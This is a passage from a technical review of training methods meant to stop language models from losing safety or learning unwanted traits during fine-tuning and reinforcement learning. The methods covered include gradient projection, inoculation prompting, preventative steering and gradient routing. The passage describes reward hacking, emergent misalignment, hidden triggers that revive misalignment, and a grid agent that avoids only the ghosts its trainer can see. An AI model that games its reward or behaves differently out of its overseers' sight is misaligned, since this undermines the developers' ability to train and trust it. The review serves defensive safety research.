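The complete update is then g_user + (ρ + c) g_align. Projection therefore takes the same step as an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses would if the weight on the alignment loss were raised from ρ to ρ + c for that step.

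The size of c depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If they are equally long and their cosine similarity is −0.05, then c is 0.05, which adds little to a ρ of 1. If the user gradient is 20 times as long at the same angle, c is 1 and the projection doubles the weight on safety. The second case is plausible with the KL loss, because the KL gradient is exactly zero at the start of training, when the model is identical to the original, and presumably stays short while the two models remain close. Projection may therefore matter most early in training, when a fixed weight on the alignment loss would have little effect.

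Yi and colleagues don't report the most informative test, which would keep the KL loss at the same weight and switch off the projection. Their closest comparison uses 20% harmful data, where SafeInstr scored 32.7%, SafeGrad with the ordinary fine-tuning loss 11.7%, and SafeGrad with the KL loss 4.4%. Some of the drop from 32.7% to 11.7% probably comes from SafeGrad's heavier weighting of safety rather than from projection. SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it full weight, while SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 others, so only about one example in eleven teaches safety.

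The results with fewer trusted examples suggest that the choice of alignment loss matters a great deal. With ten examples and 10% harmful data, SafeGrad scored 31.5% using the ordinary loss and 4.6% using the KL loss, with projection on in both runs. SafeInstr, with 100 examples and no projection, scored 16.7% on the same mixture. Projection therefore gives weak protection when the gradient it projects against represents safety poorly.

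Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4% to a minimum of 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%. The low score at small ρ could mean that projection was mainly responsible for it, or that even a lightly weighted KL loss is enough to keep the score low.

Other research suggests that a little safety training may be very effective by itself. *Safety at One Shot* reports that training on a single safety example can fully restore a model's safety after harmful fine-tuning, no matter how many harmful examples were used. The *Selective Generalization* benchmark includes both projection and a KL penalty, so the two can be compared directly.

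SafeGrad also needs more computing resources than plain fine-tuning, which took 7.3 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by processor time). SafeGrad took 14.4 with the ordinary loss and 27.7 with the KL loss. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes this kind of overhead as impractical for very large models, and uses gradients before training to choose examples that don't conflict with existing skills.

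### When harmless data damage safety

SafeGrad projects the gradient only when it detects a conflict. On clean data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02, which would leave the gradient unchanged. But fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can also make a model much less safe, and it is not clear that the gradients always conflict when this happens, so leaving the gradient unchanged may not always be safe.

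In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safe models on as few as 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from nearly zero to 85.7%. They then compared examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted least, and a random sample. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, so conflict can cause the damage but isn't necessary for it.

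Guo and colleagues' explanation involves curvature, which the first-order calculation behind projection ignores. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still represented a harmful request as something to refuse, but in the last layers the signal to comply had become stronger than the signal to refuse. They estimated the curvature of the safety behavior, meaning how sharply it responds to small weight changes in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the final layer, this curvature had increased 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz used as a control. When curvature is high, a step with no first-order effect on safety can still noticeably damage it.

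Two other groups did find conflict in harmless data. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) found that both harmful and harmless datasets produced gradients that would degrade safety, including when it tested two existing defenses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that the directions useful for new tasks were often negatively correlated with those that support safety. The groups used different models, data and measures of conflict, which may account for the disagreement. Even if harmless data caused no conflict and the projection did nothing, SafeGrad would still give some protection, because it adds the gradient of an alignment loss at every step.

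Zhang and colleagues also found that safety gradients occupy only a few dimensions, while gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes conflicting components along this whole subspace instead of along a single alignment gradient. They report that it recovers nearly all of the original safety while maintaining performance on the new task. If safety gradients occupy so few dimensions, protecting safety should interfere little with learning the new task. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) makes a related proposal, that fine-tuning undoes earlier training along one persistent direction set early in the model's training. A developer who could identify that direction might block updates along it without seeing the customer's data.

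### Protecting general skills from safety training

Sun and colleagues use projection in the opposite way, to protect a model's general skills while training it to be safer. Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. Their method, OGPSA, treats this loss as another case of catastrophic forgetting.

OGPSA computes one gradient for each general ability it should protect. The experiments used two, one from examples of helpful answers and one from examples about truthfulness. OGPSA then removes the safety gradient's component in the subspace these gradients span. It recomputes the subspace every few steps because the protected gradients change as the weights do. Like OGD but unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes this component even when keeping it would have improved the protected abilities.

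The experiments used two kinds of safety training, separately and in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce safe replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer the better of two replies. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both stages. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
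|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The model kept nearly all of its new safety and recovered the ability to follow instructions, which is good evidence that removing two directions can leave most of an update intact. OGPSA reduced safety more on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering the WildChat score from 59.4 to 45.8 and the StrongReject score from 99.9 to 94.5.

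The headline figure is less informative. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain over the original Qwen model from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages relative changes over ten tests, so a small absolute change on a test with a very low starting score has a large effect. A 2.5-point rise on SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement, while a 12-point rise on IFEval, where the model does reasonably well, contributes less than two.

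As expected, the SimpleQA score depended on which gradients were protected. Under DPO alone, ordinary training lowered it to 1.57. Protecting only helpfulness brought it to 1.94, protecting only truthfulness to 3.17, and protecting both to 3.35. Updating the subspace was just as important. The score was 3.35 with an update every five steps, 2.91 with one every ten, and 1.50 with none, which was no better than training without projection. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning, GPM, which keeps the subspace it stored for an old task, scored 1.06 on SimpleQA, while OGPSA scored 3.61.

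By the first-order account, removing part of the safety gradient should slow the reduction of the safety loss. Yet under DPO, the Qwen model's StrongReject score rose from 63.6 to 72.6, and the share of successful attacks in a test with automatically optimized jailbreaks fell from 54% to 24%. Perhaps the projection removed updates that fit the training pairs without making the model safer on new prompts. If so, it helps partly by regularizing training in general, not only by protecting the skills it was meant to protect.

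In the OGPSA experiments, the method took about three hours, compared with under two for plain supervised fine-tuning and four for training with general examples mixed in. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, projecting the safety gradient onto directions that should leave general abilities unchanged.

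### Confining reinforcement learning to trusted directions

Neither of these methods is designed for a grading loophole that nobody has noticed. Deng and colleagues' trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) might stop a model from learning to exploit even that kind of loophole, because it confines learning to directions found in clean training.

The idea came from comparing a clean reinforcement learning run with one in which the model learned to hack its reward. At steps 20 and 80, Deng and colleagues took the total change in each weight matrix and found the direction in which it moved that layer's output most. In the clean run, the directions at the two steps had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1. This is a correlation from two runs, and the larger change in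 direction could accompany learning to hack without being necessary for it.

For each weight matrix, TDGA takes the change produced by the brief clean training and keeps its top K output directions u₁ to u_K, along with their singular values σ₁ to σ_K, which measure their importance. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the gradient G of that matrix with

G∥ = UΛUᵀG

where U has the K directions as its columns and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the weights αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K). The constraint applies only to the layer's output. The model remains free to learn which inputs should trigger a change along the trusted directions. For a matrix with 2,048 rows, a rank of one leaves 1/2,048 of the matrix's dimensions open.

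Deng and colleagues tested TDGA on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward paid for exploiting it, and they measured the true reward by testing the model on problems without it. They compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that steer training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the objective. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by computing the gradient at slightly perturbed weights. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty from the objective:

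maximize J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method seeks flat regions because similar replies should usually deserve similar rewards. If a tiny change to a reply makes its proxy reward collapse, the high reward was probably a grading mistake. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested the penalty on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that learned mathematics from another language model's grades. Without regularization, the model learned to fool the grader, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. However, the paper warns that the method might favor a high proxy reward that is flat but wrong.

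A loophole that works on every problem may well be of this kind. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, neither baseline prevented the hacking:

| Method | True reward after one epoch | After two epochs | Highest at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
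| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

By the end of the second epoch, or pass through the training problems, the models trained by the other three methods could no longer solve problems without the loophole, while all three TDGA models still performed close to their best.

The timing of the two-epoch measurement favors TDGA. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9, which indicates full-blown hacking, within roughly 50 steps. With TDGA at rank 1, the model had not reached that level after 400 steps. At ranks 5 and 10, Deng and colleagues describe the model as unhacked only until step 200. Their batch sizes imply that an epoch lasted about 95 steps, so the second ended around step 190, just before the higher ranks began to fail. They describe a trade-off in which a higher rank gives the model more freedom both to learn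 the task and to find the loophole.

### Whether TDGA simply slows learning

TDGA makes each step smaller as well as changing its direction. Projection shortens the gradient by removing most of it. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, so at rank 1 the only weight is 1 and the formula is a pure projection. At any higher rank, every weight is below 1, which shortens the step further. With singular values of 5, 3 and 2, the weights would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so even the direction with the largest weight would get only half of its normal step. If a model learned everything ten times more slowly, hacking that appeared after 50 steps of ordinary training would take 500 steps to appear, which is too late to be observed in a 400-step experiment.

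Lowering the learning rate suppresses some unwanted behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it eliminated 76.5% of emergent misalignment while preserving 97.7% of performance on the target task. It might not prevent reward hacking, because the reward keeps reinforcing that behavior, but it should delay it.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that slower learning is not the whole explanation. A general slowdown should delay the wanted learning too, yet after one epoch the rank-10 model had a true reward of 0.532, higher than ordinary training ever reached. This argument is weaker if reinforcement learning started from the model already trained on the clean examples, since that model might have learned much of the mathematics from them.

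The order in which the ranks hacked is also evidence against the slowdown explanation. If the weights are equal and the gradient is equally large along every trusted direction, a rank-K step is 1/√K times as long as a rank-1 step, or about 0.45 times as long at rank 5 and 0.32 at rank 10. The higher ranks should then learn more slowly and hack later, but they hacked sooner. A higher-rank step can be longer than a rank-1 step only if the gradient is larger along one of the added directions than along the first. In that case, the choice of directions would affect how fast the model learns to hack, as Deng and colleagues propose.

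This calculation applies to plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling would cancel most of a constant shrinkage of the gradient, so the weights αᵢ would slow training much less, and slower learning would be a less likely explanation for the delay. But the rescaling would also turn the update partly out of the trusted subspace, which would make the method a less exact test of confining learning to trusted directions.

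Two more runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would use ordinary reinforcement learning with a learning rate low enough to match the size of TDGA's steps. The other would project onto K random directions instead of the trusted ones, much as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. If the random directions delayed hacking just as long while allowing the same progress in mathematics, the clean examples would be contributing nothing.

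## The case for changing what the data teach instead of blocking it

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the proxy reward kept rewarding the loophole throughout training, and at the higher ranks the model eventually found it. Some critics of projection expect the same result whenever a behavior is blocked but the data still reward it, and they would rather change what the data teach.

### Goodfire's objection to projection

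In Goodfire's February 2026 essay, chief scientist Thomas McGrath turns this view into the principle of not fighting gradient descent. His example is a text in which the model does basic math while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's math but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

The essay breaks down the gradient from this text with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, or features, often match recognizable concepts, and a language model can label them. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength sᵢ(t) at token t, and a(t) is the gradient on the residual stream at that token, the feature's score is

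average over tokens t of sᵢ(t) × (dᵢ·a(t))

Training steps go against the gradient, so a negative score means the text pushes the model toward more of the feature. The example text pushes on features for math and pirate speech, but also on features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". The essay calls the method somewhat hacky. A feature with zero strength on the text always scores zero, even if the gradient points straight along it, so the breakdown can only list concepts that are already active.

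A developer with such a list might want the model to learn the math but not the pirate speech. According to the essay, projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns pirate speech in other ways. McGrath said on *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that parts of the network that support pirate speech exist at many layers, so if the developer projects the gradient halfway through the network, training uses the parts in later layers.

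The essay publishes the breakdown of one gradient but no projection experiment, so it doesn't show how much pirate speech a model learns with the projection in place, or how long the block lasts. Its prediction that projection will "eventually" fail is hard to test without a time scale. It also says that better algorithms exist, and that some ways of changing the flow of gradients have remained effective in Goodfire's experiments, but it doesn't describe them.

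McGrath's explanation also applies most clearly to projection at a single layer, and a developer could project at every layer instead. Grant and colleagues did this with the "evil" direction, and it barely reduced the trait. Nadaf tried projecting weight gradients and failed to stop emergent misalignment. Together, these results give the objection some experimental support.

The essay cites preventative steering, gradient routing and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations. Concept ablation fine-tuning is also a form of projection, but it removes a direction from the activations as well as the gradient, as Nadaf's successful intervention does. The model then can't use that direction to lower its loss during training. Projecting only the gradient leaves the direction useful for lowering the loss and just keeps that signal from reaching the earlier layers.

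### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes that request after training. The request should already make the model likely to show the trait, so training on examples of the trait should change the model little.

This could work because the gradient is smaller for tokens the model already expects. If the model gives the next token probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit is p − 1. Suppose the next word is a pirate's "Arr" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The gradient is −0.99, so training pushes hard to make the word more likely. If the prompt asks for pirate speech and this raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.1.

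Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used capitals. However, the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalization less well.

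The same approach greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested it on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data. On insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

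Another of their experiments tested the explanation more directly. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" protected against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, even though it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitalization, so a learned association can make a prompt protective but doesn't always do so.

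Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a paper with the same main title, and sketched a theory of how it works. They assume that training continues until the model shows the trait at the level the data reward, whatever the prompt. Training therefore only has to close the gap between that level and the model's starting level under the training prompt. If the data reward a trait score of 90 and the model starts at 5, training has to add 85 points. If a prompt raises the starting score to 80, training has to add only 10, and perhaps not all of that will remain once the prompt is removed. As the theory predicts, prompts that drew out more of the trait before training left less of it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare prompts with little compute by measuring how much of the trait each one draws out before training.

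The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. If cheating scores above average, training still pushes the model to cheat more often, even when the prompt permits cheating. That pressure would disappear only if nearly every reply cheated, because then no reply would score above the others. The prompt can still change the broader lesson the model draws from cheating. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, though this figure doesn't measure the cheating itself. Riché and colleagues also warn that the prompt can lead the model to explore more of the unwanted strategies.

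### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the activations. The developer chooses a layer ℓ and adds the trait's persona vector v to the residual stream at every token:

h̃ = h + εv

Here h is the layer's normal output, h̃ is what the later layers receive, and ε sets the strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights train, and the developer removes it when training ends.

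Strong steering during training can make gradient descent reduce a trait. As a simplified example, suppose that fitting the training data requires a strength of 5 along v and the model produces 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own contribution toward 5. If steering adds 4, the total is already 5, so training leaves the model's contribution along v at 1. If steering adds 6, the total of 7 is too high, so training lowers the model's contribution toward −1. After the developer removes the steering vector, the model's strength along v is 5 with ordinary training, 1 with the weaker steering and −1 with the stronger steering.

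### How the two defenses compare

Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,681 responses chosen for their evil content, then had another model score its answers to new questions on a scale from 0 (not evil) to 100. For inoculation, they paired each training example with a random prompt from a small set asking for evil answers. Inoculation became less effective as the set grew.

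To find comparable strengths, they rewrote all the evil responses in capital letters, so that the same data taught both a harmful trait and a harmless one. They chose the smallest set of prompts that still let the model learn at least half the normal amount of capitalization, which was three prompts. They then chose the steering strength that came closest to matching that set, ε = 2. The table gives the results on a separate set of questions.

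| Defense during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Five inoculation prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three inoculation prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One inoculation prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

At the matched settings, both methods cut the evil score by about two-thirds and the capitalization by nearly half. Neither could eliminate the harmful trait while preserving the harmless one. Steering was more selective at low strength. With ε = 1, the model was about as evil as with five prompts but learned more of the capitalization.

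The loss of capitalization counts against the simplest version of explaining away, since a request for evil answers shouldn't account for capital letters. In the reverse test, a single prompt that asked only for capitals similarly reduced the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. With training settings modeled on those of Tan and colleagues, the model kept 79% of the evil score, so selectivity depends heavily on how training is set up. The defense still needs a relevant cue, since neutral prompts left 95% of the trait in place and a random steering vector left 98%.

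The methods differed most when the model already had the trait. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to an evil score of 91.7, then continued training it on evil data. Compared with continued training without a defense, steering left the score 61.0 points lower, while three inoculation prompts left it only 0.7 points lower. On a model that started at 34.3, single fixed prompts lowered the score to 25.5 on average, and steering lowered it to 2.1. This fits the simplified example, in which training reduces the trait if the steering is strong enough. If a prompt only makes the trait expected, training does not push the model to remove it.

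The loss results support the same conclusion. Before training, the average loss on the evil responses was 3.703. The inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.358, as explaining away predicts, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. Steering at ε = 2 was an effective defense, yet it raised the loss to 3.968. Weaker steering reduced the loss, most at ε = 0.75. But when Grant and colleagues trained on the ordinary evil data with ε = 1, just past that minimum, the model still reached an evil score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

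Grant and colleagues connect these results with the chain rule. Because steering adds εv at every token, the loss changes with ε at the rate

dL/dε = the sum over tokens t of ∇L(t)·v

where ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at token t. If this sum is negative, more of the trait would lower the loss, so ordinary training tends to strengthen it. If the sum is positive, training tends to weaken it. The loss stops falling exactly where the sum changes sign. Up to that point, steering explains the trait away. Beyond it, steering supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and training pushes back. A rising loss isn't protective by itself, though, since a random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much without preventing the trait.

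Neither method was consistently better across models and traits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. On the Qwen model, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Supplying one trait can also affect others. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered against hallucination while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the highest strength, the model still hallucinated in 77.3% of cases, but the share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. But steering against sycophancy on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model raised compliance with unsafe requests on one test from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores hardly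 changed, so checking only those scores would have missed both effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Auditing the data and changing the reward

Both defenses require the developer to name the trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) first search the training data for unwanted lessons and then try to remove them. They work with preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen reply and a rejected one.

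Their audit runs a sparse autoencoder on both replies and groups features that tend to be active together. It then looks for parts of the dataset where a group appears more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the data. On Dolci, a widely used open dataset, these differences predicted how training changed Llama-3.1-8B with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). A version for specific kinds of prompt was less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. The audit found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and training on Dolci did make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also found examples that rewarded flattering replies to physics questions.

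For the second step, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The best possible model gives reply y to prompt x a probability

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. If the reward is a sum of separate rewards for correct math and pirate speech, the exponential splits into one factor for each. For example, if pirate speech adds β × ln 10 to the reward, a pirate reply becomes ten times as likely relative to an equally good plain one. Changing what the data teach means removing that factor while leaving the one for math in place.

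Reward shaping does this directly by scoring each reply for the unwanted concept and training on r − λs, where s is the score and λ is the strength of the correction. Bhalla and colleagues treat inoculation prompting, steering and data filtering as other ways to remove the same factor. Filtering leaves out the examples or tokens that teach the concept. Reward shaping and filtering follow Goodfire's principle most literally because they change the objective itself.

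In a controlled test, the researchers altered 5% of the training data to teach Llama-3.1-8B one of five traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering individual tokens worked less well for traits spread across a whole reply.

The results on the real dataset were more mixed. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the most consistent at restoring refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from that experiment. Steering on the chosen replies also worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model after training. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to bypass the steering, because the steering was meant to strengthen refusal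 while the data weakened it. Steering worked better when they added the refusal vector on the rejected replies, so that the vector accounted for the refusals the data were penalizing.

This qualifies Goodfire's principle. Whether steering works against gradient descent depends on how the developer applies it, and gradient descent can counteract a method that changes the model's activations just as it can counteract a projection.

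The formula also assumes that the reward divides into independent concepts. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they often reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. They had similar trouble with four behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up links to sensitive resources. The data for flattery about physics contained few examples of flattery on other subjects, which made it hard to separate the behavior from everything else the examples taught. Overlap between wanted and unwanted lessons therefore limits both these methods and projection.

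### When the trait remains available

Explaining away the trait with an inoculation prompt reduces the pressure on the model to show it without the prompt, but doesn't train the model to lose the ability. Training still reinforces the trait whenever the prompt is present, so a model could fit the data perfectly by learning to behave badly with the prompt and well without it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found on three datasets that inoculated models gave aligned answers to standard test questions but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts with a similar form, and even some with the opposite meaning, had the same effect. Misalignment was less common when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it didn't disappear. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the instruction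 "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived the unwanted behavior most strongly also produced activations closer to those in the inoculation context. Using an unfamiliar cue doesn't prevent the behavior from returning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the unwanted context with a specially created token, and every tested prompt containing that token increased misalignment, as did many prompts that used an English synonym instead.

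Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, so hidden triggers aren't unique to inoculation. They matter most to a developer who relies on standard tests, which may not include any of the triggers. Inoculation still makes bad behavior rarer in ordinary use, so hidden triggers matter less if that is the aim.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid these triggers by supplying the trait through weights instead of a prompt. They trained a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then froze it and left it attached while a second adapter learned the main task. After training, they discarded the first adapter. Because the frozen adapter already produced the trait, training pushed the second adapter less toward learning it.

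The frozen adapter also works for behaviors that a prompt can't produce. In one test, researchers trained a model on French text written in a cipher it didn't know. They wanted it to learn French without learning to write in the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the model use the cipher, but the model trained with the frozen adapter learned some French without reliably learning the cipher.

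Across nine tests on five model families, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering came next, ahead of concept ablation, the only projection method in the comparison. The results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were than the best alternatives. The basic adapter created fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the wanted trait. A version that adjusted the strength of both adapters for each input kept more of the wanted trait, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less and created more triggers.

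## The case for letting the behavior form and then deleting it

Gradient routing, like Riché and colleagues' frozen adapter, ends with the developer discarding the weights that hold the unwanted trait. In gradient routing, however, those weights learn the trait during the main training. The developer leaves the loss unchanged and chooses which weights each training example may update. Labeled examples of the unwanted behavior update only a part of the network set aside for deletion.

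Letting the behavior form in set-aside weights and then deleting them avoids Goodfire's objection to projection, because the model remains free to lower its loss. If cheating earns reward, the set-aside weights can learn to cheat, so there is less pressure on gradient descent to find a way around a block. The developer can also choose in advance where the behavior should form, instead of having to find the direction along which it grows. This works only if some of the bad examples are labeled and the behavior does end up in the chosen location.

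The arithmetic of routing is a special case of projection. Suppose a network has three weights, the third is set aside for the unwanted behavior, and a labeled bad example has the gradient (3, 1, 2). Routing replaces this with (0, 0, 2), the same result as projection that blocks the axes of the first two weights. But projection is meant to keep the model from learning the behavior at all, while routing lets the model learn it in the third weight.

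### Expand, route and ablate

In their 2024 paper, Cloud and colleagues route gradients by modifying backpropagation, which ordinarily finds the gradient at a point v in the network by adding up contributions from every point u that v feeds into. Routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the developer can set separately for each training example:

routed gradient at v = sum over u of α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

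If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops the example from changing earlier weights through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

To remove an ability, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some of a network's layers and train the network from scratch. On unwanted examples, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. They then delete the new neurons and train the network very briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

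One test used a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. The goal was a model that predicts most stories well but does badly on those that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labeled, leaving them all out of training removed the ability to predict them most robustly. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of that ability than leaving out the labeled stories did. However, routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

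### How absorption could cover unlabeled examples

Routing can beat filtering even though both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labeled examples creates features in the set-aside region that are useful for a broader task. These features also help the model predict related unlabeled examples. That leaves smaller errors for training to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

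In a simplified example, suppose a behavior is fully learned when c + e = 1, where c is its strength in the ordinary weights and e is its strength in the set-aside weights. Both start at 0, and each update is proportional to the remaining gap, 1 − c − e. Labeled examples raise only e, while unlabeled examples raise c and e equally. If the labeled examples come first, e reaches 1 and c stays at 0. If labeled and unlabeled examples alternate, e grows twice as fast as c, and training ends with e = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Deleting the set-aside weights then leaves a third of the behavior. Filtering out the labeled half and training without set-aside weights would leave all of it, because the unlabeled half would eventually raise c to 1.

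For this to happen, the set-aside weights must be active when the model predicts unlabeled examples. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each kind of data its own module and activates only one at a time. In the story experiment, it treated unlabeled forest stories as ordinary ones, so the forest module was inactive when the model predicted them. Deleting that module removed the model's ability to predict forest stories only when every forest story had a label.

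Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few words could localize a wider topic. They trained a model with 303 million weights so that predictions of the word "California" could update only one entry of the residual stream across a range of layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that entry included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

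In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words into one region. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge would return. The loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.03 on general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement barely changed the virology result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

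Another experiment comes closer to reward hacking. An agent on a small grid was supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the trainer could see which it had reached only in some episodes. The agent could tell which squares the trainer could see. Ordinary training with a penalty for visible ghosts taught it to avoid visible ghosts but head for nearby ones the trainer couldn't see. Cloud and colleagues instead used the visible episodes to train separate diamond and ghost modules, then relied on the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares visible, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The trainer's observations affected which module learned each behavior but not how much reward the agent received, so the agent gained nothing by misbehaving out of sight.

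### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. In every transformer block, it sets aside some of the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and some of the neurons. It then divides the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
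|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Only the set-aside weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |
| Labeled as wanted | All except the set-aside weights | Only the remaining weights |

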